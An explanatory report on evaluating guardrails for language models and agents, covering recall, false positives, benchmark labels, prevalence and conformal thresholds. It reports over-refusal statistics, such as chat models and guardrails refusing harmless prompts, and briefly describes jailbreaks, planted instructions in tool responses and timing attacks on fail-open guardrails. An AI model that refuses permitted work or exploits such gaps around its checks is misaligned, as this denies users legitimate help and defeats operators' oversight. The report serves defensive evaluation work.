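# How to measure guardrails for AI systems: safety, factual grounding, bias and adaptive thresholds

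## What is a guardrail, and what can be measured about it?

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that allows, blocks, corrects or escalates the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions. Most guardrails are used with large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt, or with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Companies use guardrails to block requests for dangerous information, stop invented facts from reaching customers, catch discriminatory text and prevent unauthorised actions.

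Safety training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that the model itself refuses harmful requests. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They note that a jailbreak works only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents' tool use, gives the usual argument for having both, which is that an operator can add an outside check without retraining the model, and the check catches some of the mistakes that a trained model still makes.

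### Positions and kinds

Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four points at which a guardrail can inspect traffic: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. Tool responses need their own check because a retrieved web page or document can contain instructions that a third party planted for the agent to follow. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds the agent's stored memory to the inputs worth checking. It also describes a very simple guardrail that lets the agent retrieve sources only from a list of trusted web addresses. Output checks take more time and computation than input checks because they have to wait for the model's text and process more of it.

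A guardrail checks content only at the points where a control is configured. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent's guardrail filters violent content in the user's input and the final output, but it has no control on the agent's tool calls, so they go out unfiltered.

Some guardrails consist of rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes an elaborate version, in which a separate program checks each refund or account change that an agent proposes against a formal policy, given the state of the database and the agent's earlier actions, and then allows or blocks it. Rules behave predictably but miss cases their writers did not foresee. Other guardrails are trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. One example is Llama Guard, Meta's family of small language models for sorting text into hazard categories. *AgentTrust* points out that Llama Guard classifies a command that erases a disk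 by the words around it, not by the fact that it can't be undone.

A language model can also serve as a judge that reads the written policy and the case, then answers "allow" or "block". Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, tried four designs for Uber's customer-facing agents and chose a judge. A fine-tuned classifier did worse on agents missing from its training data, and a library of example messages took too much work to maintain.

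Using a comparably capable model as a judge to monitor every exchange could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper's alternative is a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. The model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 learned numbers, and in a preliminary comparison it outscored far larger language models. Operators can also combine probes and judges. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe when its score is very low or very high and send the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a judge. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though with wide error bars.

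### From a message to a verdict

Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of harmless text in its violence category. The message is a mild hard negative, a harmless case that looks harmful.

The guardrail starts from a policy, a written description of what it should catch. In this example, the policy covers language about physical actions intended to hurt or kill. This is a safety guardrail, which compares each case against a description of harmful content or conduct. A grounding guardrail compares an answer against the source material available to the system. A bias guardrail compares text against a description of discriminatory language, or compares how the system treats different groups of people.

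The classifier then scores the message for severity. Microsoft's uses four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the thank-you note belongs at "safe". The guardrail acts on anything at or above the threshold the operator has chosen, say medium. It may only annotate the message, or it may block it, in which case the user's software receives an error and the model never answers. The thank-you note passes, though a rule that blocked every message containing "bomb" would have stopped it.

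Many guardrails give a finer score than four levels. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the result:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the average of the activations over the whole message, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The guardrail acts if the score exceeds the threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, without changing the probe.

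### The four outcomes

A guardrail can be right or wrong when it stops a message, and right or wrong when it lets one through. Pal and colleagues tested their guardrail on 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some messages were ordinary, some were attacks, and some merely fell outside the assistant's job. The guardrail should stop the last two kinds, and this report loosely calls both "harmful" here.

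| | Guardrail blocked | Guardrail allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to stop | 949 (true positives) | 47 (false negatives) | 996 |
| Ought to pass | 36 (false positives) | 968 (true negatives) | 1,004 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail flags (949 / 996 = 95.3%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (36 / 1,004 = 3.6%). These two rates define the guardrail's operating point, and both rise or fall together when the operator changes the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (949 / (949 + 36) = 96.3%). This precision figure applies only when about half the messages should be blocked, as in this test, and that is rare in other traffic.

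F1 folds precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 95.8%

This measure ignores the 968 harmless messages that passed, and it gives a missed attack the same weight as a wrongly blocked customer, which few operators would agree to. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95.9% here. It is badly misleading when harm is rare, because a guardrail that blocks nothing is then right almost all the time.

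AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. This guardrail gives only two scores, block and allow, so a harmful message scores above a harmless one only when the guardrail blocks the first and allows the second. That happens in 0.953 × 0.964 = 91.9% of pairs. In another 8.0%, both messages get the same verdict, and adding half of that brings the AUROC to 0.958. With graded scores, AUROC is calculated by comparing every harmful case with every harmless one, which requires no threshold. *Undercurrent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 for a probe that separates toxic from non-toxic comments, so the harmless comment gets the higher score in roughly one pair out of six. The AUROC doesn't show how many harmless comments the probe would block in use, because that depends on the threshold.

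All of these figures depend on correct labels and on the mix of cases in the test, so a recall figure has to be reported with the kind of harm it covers. When Uber's judge had only a general description of the agent, it stopped 92.6% of the attacks and 57.3% of the out-of-scope requests. Its overall recall of 75.0% does not reflect its performance on either kind. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a version of Llama Guard flagged 85% of one set of violations, with a false positive rate of 9%, and 54% of another set, which consisted of instructions planted in an agent's data, with a false positive rate of 10%.

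Measured error rates also depend on what counts as one case. *DreamGuard* (2026) treats an agent's whole run as one case and counts it as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step. A single false alarm in a run of fifty harmless steps therefore makes the whole run a false positive.

### Detector, system and world

Recall and similar metrics measure how well the detector classifies labeled cases. An operator also wants to know how the whole system behaves with the guardrail on, and how much real-world harm the guardrail prevents. Reports often present a figure for one of these as if it measured another.

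Wang and colleagues measure the first two separately. Their pass guardrail rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through. Their attack success rate is the share that ends in a harmful answer, which can be much lower because the model may refuse what the guardrail missed. In an example from NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, based on 215 interactions with a company chatbot, the model and its instructions detected 75% of policy violations without any guardrail. Adding three guardrails raised the share to 98.9%, so that figure measures the whole system rather than the recall of the guardrails.

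A better detector does not necessarily make a system safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on office-type digital tasks behind a guardrail that forecast the consequences of each action and blocked actions with a predicted violation. They then changed the information the guardrail used. In one condition, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. In another, they reversed the forecasts. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

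| Basis for the guardrail's verdict | Adherence to safety rules | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Trial runs in the sandbox did not raise the safety score, and the agent finished less of its work, even though a trial run is better evidence about a single action than a forecast. The finding is the lack of improvement, since the 0.4-point drop in safety is too small to be meaningful. Zhao and colleagues observed that violations still occurred later in the run, after steps that the sandbox had cleared. The detector with deliberately reversed forecasts had the best safety score of the four, presumably because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Ranking the guardrails by safety score alone, without a task score, would have put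 that one first.

Harm prevented in the world is harder still to measure, and counts of blocked messages do not measure it. Pal and colleagues warn that block rates are not even error rates, because a rise may come from more attacks or from more false alarms, and labelled samples are needed to distinguish the two. They also say that their benchmark, which runs no tools, does not measure whether the guardrail prevents unauthorised actions. Measuring prevented harm would require knowing whether the blocked person then gave up, rephrased the request or took it to another system, which a set of labelled messages cannot show.

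### What the protection costs

The most direct harm from a guardrail is the legitimate work it blocks. Among the models that Pal and colleagues tried as judges, the smallest let through 11% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the model that Uber deployed. But it approved only 49% to 67% of ordinary customer messages, while the deployed model approved 99% or more.

Delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. In NVIDIA's example, adding three guardrails raised the average from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. An average doesn't show how slow the slowest calls are, so Uber sets its target at the 90th percentile, requiring nine out of ten calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Its guardrail met that target at every load tested, with a 90th percentile of about 60 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of calls took more than 100 milliseconds once traffic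 reached 30 requests a second.

The computation a guardrail needs varies widely with its design. The forecasting guardrail in Zhao and colleagues' experiment made the models process about 6.3 times as much text per task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation its jailbreak guardrail needs. The earlier system added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The new one runs a linear probe on every exchange and a larger classifier only on those the probe flags. It uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which nobody acts on the verdicts.

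A guardrail is also software that can crash, so someone has to choose what happens when it does. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes two options for an agent's tool calls. A fail-closed system refuses the call when the guardrail doesn't respond. A fail-open system lets the call run and, in the product that Shaw studied, records that the call was not checked. Failing closed makes the system less available, which can itself be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, rejects ordinary actions when its guardrail is down but suggests authorising a few emergency actions, such as stopping, in advance.

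Failing open is nevertheless common. It is the default in Shaw's product, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or too slow, a request still completes unfiltered, with an error marker in the response. Measured recall then overstates the protection, because tests usually count only the cases on which the guardrail returned a verdict. If a fail-open guardrail has a recall of 95.3% but is unavailable for 1% of requests, its recall over all traffic is 94.3%, assuming outages occur at random. But outages may not be random. Each worker process in Shaw's system accepts at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more with an error that the agent cannot distinguish from an outage, so an attacker who can generate enough traffic may be able to choose when the guardrail is off.

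## How is safety detection scored, and who decides the right verdict?

Someone must decide which cases are harmful before researchers can calculate a guardrail's recall. A safety benchmark records these decisions as labels on a set of harmful and harmless cases, and usually sorts the harmful ones into categories based on a written policy. Researchers run the guardrail on every case and compare its verdicts with the labels.

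*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from published policies. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and a language model extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote cases that broke a given rule. A further prompt produced harmless versions on the same topic, so a guardrail can't score well just by recognising the topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 cases, about half of them harmful. Many commercial guardrails do not reveal their scores, so Kang and colleagues report recall, false positive rate and F1, which need only a verdict on each case.

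### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A benchmark with only obvious cases measures over-blocking, the flagging of harmless material, poorly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 handwritten hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others ask about violence in video games, historical atrocities or the definition of a crime. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of these prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The test was meant for chat models, but guardrail developers now use the same prompts to count false positives.

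A system that lets everything through gets a perfect score on those 250 harmless prompts. To catch such systems, Röttger and colleagues added 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, such as turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". One Mistral model, for example, fully refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts but also complied with the most dangerous prompts.

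The same problem arises with guardrails. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares three of them on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a newer test of over-blocking. Llama Guard blocked 22 prompts, GradSafe blocked two and JBShield none. The paper attributes the two lower figures to more permissive detection rules, since Llama Guard also stopped more attacks. A false positive rate on hard negatives is therefore difficult to interpret without that guardrail's recall at the same threshold. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports enough to judge both false positives and recall. Its guardrail flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (4.8%) and had an F1 of 95.6% on the whole set.

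Papers also differ in how they count over-blocking. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes refusals by the model behind the guardrail. In its tests, a system with a mid-sized guard model failed to answer 26% of 100 harmless prompts and 35% of 400 prompts sampled from OR-Bench. Without the guardrail, the model refused 8% of the first set.

Over-blocking tests are difficult by design, so their results overstate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Versions of the guardrail in *PGuard* (2026) blocked on average 6% to 15% of the user prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, but 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries from real use.

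### Fourteen guardrails on one benchmark

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 freely available guardrails on 79,331 text samples. They combined four existing datasets and kept the samples that fell under violence, hate speech, harassment, threats, profanity, sexual content, self-harm or health misinformation. Of these, 43,393 count as harmful and 35,938 as harmless. They rank the guardrails by recall, which they conclude is the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging harmless content.

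The table shows eight of the 14, with a made-up rule that flags every sample for comparison.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31.2% | 76.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25.1% | 72.6% |
| PoliteGuard | 110 million | 58.7% | 53.7% | 57.8% |
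| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 11.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11.0% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7.2% | 38.0% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 10.1% | 25.4% |
| Flag everything | none | 100% | 100% | 70.7% |

The paper does not list false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Qwen3Guard caught about 36,440 harmful samples with a precision of 68.8%, so it must have flagged about 52,970 samples. About 16,530 of those were harmless, or 46% of all harmless samples. The paper's confusion matrices (tables of the four outcomes) give the same rate for Qwen3Guard but higher rates for every other guardrail, for example 27% instead of 11% for Llama Guard 4. The table above uses the rates that agree with the paper's accuracy and AUROC figures.

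A guardrail that stops nearly half of all harmless text would be unusable in most products, and it comes first here only because false positives do not affect the ranking. The rule that flags everything would beat it with a recall of 100%. That rule also does well on F1. Its precision equals the share of harmful samples, 54.7%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.547 × 1 / (0.547 + 1) = 0.707

which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 guardrails. AUROC is harder to fool. The rule gives every case the same verdict, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and by that measure Qwen3Guard drops from first place to seventh.

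All the harmless samples came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. The other three datasets contain only harmful samples, so a guardrail cannot produce a false positive on them. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, flagging every sample gives an F1 of 0.637, which beats nine of the 14.

Recall also varied widely by category. Averaged over the guardrails, it was 78% for suicide and self-harm, a category with only 173 samples, and 43% for threats. EthicalEye, a small classifier, had the highest recall on profanity, 92%, but found only 19% of the violent content. Some of this variation reflects what the developers set out to detect. PoliteGuard sorts polite from impolite text, and MetaHateBERT looks for hate speech. ShieldGemma flagged 14% of the profanity, which is outside the four categories it covers, but it flagged only 17% of the harassment even though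 harassment is one of the four. The benchmark can't show whether a guardrail with high recall in one category also over-blocks there, because the harmless samples have no category.

### How the labels shape the result

RealToxicityPrompts supplied 85% of the samples. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, had rated each fragment's opening and continuation separately. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two ratings for each of seven kinds of toxicity and labelled the sample unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5. Recall on this benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with another classifier. Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluated only prompts, not responses. If the guardrails received only the openings, one of the two ratings behind each label was for text they didn't receive.

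The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off has a large effect. At 0.3, 90.6% of the benchmark counts as harmful, and at 0.7 only 24.4% does. Moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Qwen3Guard's precision from 0.965 to 0.338 and raises its recall from 0.712 to 0.923, even though its verdicts stay the same. In the paper's results, each of the top five guardrails has a higher F1 at 0.4 than at 0.5, although the paper justifies 0.5 as the point where F1 peaks. The paper also argues that the ranking by recall is stable across cut-offs. This is true of the top three, but PoliteGuard falls from fourth place at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7.

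It matters even more how the scoring treats Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", which sits alongside "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this as content whose classification may reasonably differ by context or policy. Strict mode counts such content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe and also reported the results when it is not.

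| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 46.0% | 1st |
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 6.9% | 10th |

They defend their choice by saying that it catches 37% more harmful content and raises F1. But the false positive rates, again calculated from recall and precision, also rise. Qwen3Guard answered "controversial" for about 37% of the harmful samples and 39% of the harmless ones, so a sample with that verdict was no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random from the benchmark.

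The technical report has a similar weakness. Its average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the labels.

### The case for ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues answer the complaint about false positives by pointing to the guardrails at the other end of their ranking. They argue that a guardrail that finds only a quarter of the harmful content is inadequate, even if nearly everything it flags is harmful. Other evidence suggests that low recall is the more common fault. The 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested on social media content had an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479. The maintainers of GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets, rejected the area under the precision-recall curve, a popular summary metric, because they found that it overemphasised precision and hid poor recall.

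How serious each type of error is also depends on the product, as the testing company Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison it ran in partnership with NVIDIA. In child safety or medical diagnosis, a single miss may be unacceptable, whereas a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses more easily than constant false alarms. False alarms do less harm when a flag only sends the case to a second check, as in the probe-and-judge combination that Kramár and colleagues tested.

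These are good reasons to give misses more weight, but not to leave false positives out of the ranking, since a rule that flags everything never misses. Comparing recall at similar false positive rates is fairer, and it supports part of what Harsh and colleagues say. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard has a recall of 46.75% and a false positive rate of 6.9%. At nearly the same false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard finds only 24.9% of the harmful samples. Llama Guard 4 finds 33.3% and also flags more harmless text. On these labels, then, a low false positive rate doesn't explain either guardrail's low recall. The top of the ranking is less clear, because strict Qwen3Guard catches more harm than Nemotron but also blocks far more harmless text. The choice between them depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harm is in the traffic.

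### When people disagree about what is harmful

Human labels would not settle every case either. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether an AI system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 cases combining images and text. They agreed on 85.5%, so a guardrail that copied one of them perfectly would appear wrong about one time in seven when scored against the other.

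*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree. They may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a whole exchange instead of only the model's reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. Or annotators may understand the policy equally well but hold different values, sometimes along demographic lines. The remedies are, respectively, better training for annotators, clearer wording, and a discussion about whose view should count, but a majority vote doesn't show which of these a benchmark needs.

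*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) records some of the disagreement in its labels. Three language models judge each request or response, and their combined verdicts place it on a five-level scale. The models must agree unanimously to place a case at either end, and disputed cases fall in the three middle levels. On a separate set with known labels, the share of unsafe cases rose with each level. Developers can use such labels to see whether a guardrail fails on clear violations or only on disputed ones, which a single recall figure doesn't show.

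Policies also differ between deployments, and a guardrail built for one may do badly under another. Llama Guard 4 found 75.9% of the harmful cases that Kang and colleagues derived from cybersecurity policies, but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act. The guardrail may still do its intended job, since an operator who needs only a filter for violence has little use for a test on AI regulation. The low score matters if the operator assumed that "unsafe" covered both.

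The test set in *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, with answers from four models. Three other language models labelled everything by majority vote. The next table compares F1 scores for the same guardrails on three benchmarks.

| Guardrail | Harsh and colleagues | GuardSet-X, lowest to highest of 12 areas | TRACE, prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 73.4% | 55.0% to 86.5% | 86.4% |
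| Llama Guard 4 | 46.8% | 5.3% to 83.5% | 66.5% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 58.6% | 0% to 26.8% | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 38.0% | not tested | 87.0% |
| Flag everything | 70.7% | about 67% | about 73% |

F1 depends on the share of harmful cases, so small differences between columns mean little. The jump for gpt-oss-safeguard, from 38% to 87%, is too large for that share to explain. This guardrail applies a policy that the operator supplies at the time of use, so its score depends on the policy's wording as well as the labels. Artificial Analysis had to write its own policy to test it, with an exception for harmless mentions of sensitive topics in education, news and fiction. A guardrail can be called strict or lenient only for a particular policy and set of cases. ShieldGemma, for example, missed more than half of the harmful samples in the 14-guardrail study and flagged few harmless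 ones, while Wu and colleagues found that it over-blocked severely.

Independent testing prevents vendors from choosing the benchmarks and settings that suit their product. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, whose public leaderboard covers prompts in five languages. Granite Guardian leads it with an average F1 of 86.4%. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents this result as independent confirmation and adds that the developers had not tested their models on some of these benchmarks before. An independent result is better evidence than a vendor's own test, but GuardBench's 40 datasets keep their original labels, and a high average does not show that a guardrail fits a particular operator's policy. ShieldGemma, for example, has an F1 of 77% on GuardBench's English prompts but scored between 0% and 26.8% on GuardSet-X.

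### Asking for the evidence

A guardrail may reach the correct verdict because of the wrong passage, so TRACE also tests whether guardrails can point to the text that justifies their verdicts. It covers the prompt, the final answer and the reasoning trace, which is the text some models write while working towards an answer. In one example, a user wants to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its final answer, but its reasoning trace describes ways to do it. The 18 guardrails averaged an F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning traces.

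The three labelling models also had to quote the passage behind each label. Wu and colleagues kept a quotation only if its author had voted with the majority and the words appeared exactly in the source. Human annotators took over where no quotation survived. The score for a guardrail's evidence measures overlapping words:

TokenF1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the guardrail's evidence + words in the reference evidence)

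The best result was 14.9%, for the guardrail YuFeng-XGuard on reasoning traces. Scores may be low partly because the metric penalises length. A guardrail that gives 40 words of evidence, including all ten words of the reference passage, scores 2 × 10 / (40 + 10) = 40%. But Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which the guardrail Octopus correctly flagged the prompt, reasoning and answer, but its explanations failed to identify the harmful passages.

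Even a good explanation may not describe how the guardrail reached its verdict. Oesterling and colleagues raise this doubt about both human and AI annotators, and they infer each annotator's working rules from past labels instead of asking for reasons. Explanations are still useful for settling disputed verdicts. When gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products, its explanation showed that it had treated a general overview as unqualified financial advice. A banking assistant's operator could correct that by rewording the policy.

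## Where should the threshold sit when harmful cases are rare?

Many benchmarks contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but in real traffic harm is usually much rarer. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guardrail for Taiwanese usage. Its raw material included 21,012 distinct prompts that people had typed to a Taiwanese chatbot. Automatic scorers picked out 930 of these for people to check, and 48 turned out to be harmful, or about 0.2% of all the prompts. The true share may be somewhat higher, since nobody checked the rest.

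Suppose a guardrail with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 interactions, and the prevalence of harm is 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful interactions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%, so eleven out of twelve alerts are false. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

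The numerator is the share of all interactions that are harmful and flagged. The second term in the denominator is the share that are harmless but flagged. When harm is rare, this term is usually much larger than the numerator.

| Recall | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

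Perfect recall would barely improve precision, but cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it almost sixfold. Uber's guardrail had a precision of 96.3% on a test set in which half the messages were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be 2.6% at a prevalence of 0.1%, or one harmful message in 1,000. *StepShield* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a monitor for agents and gives a precision of about 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that evaluations of deepfake defences report precision for a stated prevalence, which would also suit guardrails.

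When harmful cases are rare, a small change in the false positive rate can matter a lot, yet it barely shows up on a balanced test set. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared two thresholds for the same email classifier, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 0.6%. On a test set that was about half phishing and spam, the stricter threshold raised F1 from 0.994 to 0.995. At a prevalence of 2%, it cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

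### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC compares harmful cases with harmless ones in pairs, so it is the same whether harmful cases make up half of the traffic or a thousandth of it. It also gives most of its weight to thresholds that no operator would choose. AUROC is recall averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. If 1% of harmless cases scored above every harmful case and the other 99% scored below them all, the AUROC would be 0.99, but the guardrail would catch no harmful cases at any false positive rate below 1%.

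Some researchers therefore average recall only over low false positive rates. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) uses the range from 0% to 10%. By this measure, the language models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash score almost the same on harmful requests (0.479 and 0.476). But GLM catches more harmful requests when it may flag 5% of safe ones (51.2% against 46.6%), and DeepSeek catches more at 10% (87.3% against 80.5%). An operator who knows what false positive rate is acceptable learns more from the recall at that rate than from the average.

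### A budget for false alarms

One way to set a threshold is to fix the share of harmless cases that the guardrail may flag, called α here. The operator collects a reference set of n harmless cases that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the guardrail acts on any case that scores above it. This is a form of split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for machine learning in general. It requires no harmful examples.

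The method works because a new harmless case from the same source as the reference set is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it lands above position k with a probability of at most α. The "+ 1" corrects for small samples. With 100 reference cases and a budget of 1%, the formula sets the threshold at the 100th score, which a new harmless case exceeds with a probability of 1/101. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the 99th score and the probability would be 2/101, almost double the budget. If the set has fewer than 99 cases, k is larger than n and no score in the set is high enough for a 1% budget. A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases.

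This guarantee holds on average over the reference sets the operator might have drawn, so any one set can give a worse rate. Bista and colleagues drew repeated samples from their reference emails with a budget of 1%. They found an average false positive rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for sets of 100 emails and 0.2 points for sets of 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a stronger guarantee, an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate that holds for every threshold at once.

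The reference set also has to resemble the traffic. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold on emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate mail from another collection, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. Harmful cases in the reference set cause the opposite error, which *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines. With 2,000 cases and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 1,981st lowest score. If 20 of the cases are harmful and have the highest scores, the threshold is the lowest of those 20 scores. The guardrail then raises very few false alarms, but it misses any harmful case that scores no higher than the threshold.

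### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

A budget is of little use if the guardrail gives many cases the same score. Bista and colleagues asked two general language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers across the whole collection, and GPT-4o 10. A threshold can't separate emails with the same score, so they all fall on the same side of it.

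For Claude, a threshold chosen on a separate validation set to meet a 1% false positive budget gave a false positive rate of 4.0%. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Bista and colleagues present the lower false positive rate as an advantage of the conformal guarantee. But the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a fourfold overshoot. The 1% point probably fell inside a block of tied scores, which the validation threshold flagged and the conformal threshold left out. For GPT-4o, leaving out the tied block reduced recall to 56.4%. Averaging three runs of the model on each email produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with false positives still within the budget.

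Guardrails that write out their reasoning before the verdict can have a similar problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a reasoning guardrail with ResponseGuard, a smaller model that scores a response directly. The reasoning guardrail put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of harmless cases score one, an operator can stay within that limit only with a threshold so high that most harmful cases also pass.

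Na tested a single reasoning guardrail, but earlier work found the same effect in other models. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to detect unsafe text. With reasoning, it had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3% at its default threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. They also measured the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. For one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end, as high as the score of a real violation.

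Ovalle and colleagues provide a broader and less tidy comparison. Their own guardrail, Iris, outputs scores without generating text. The table shows how Iris and four of the models they compared it with performed on requests.

| Guardrail | F1 at default | False positive rate at default | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
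| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |

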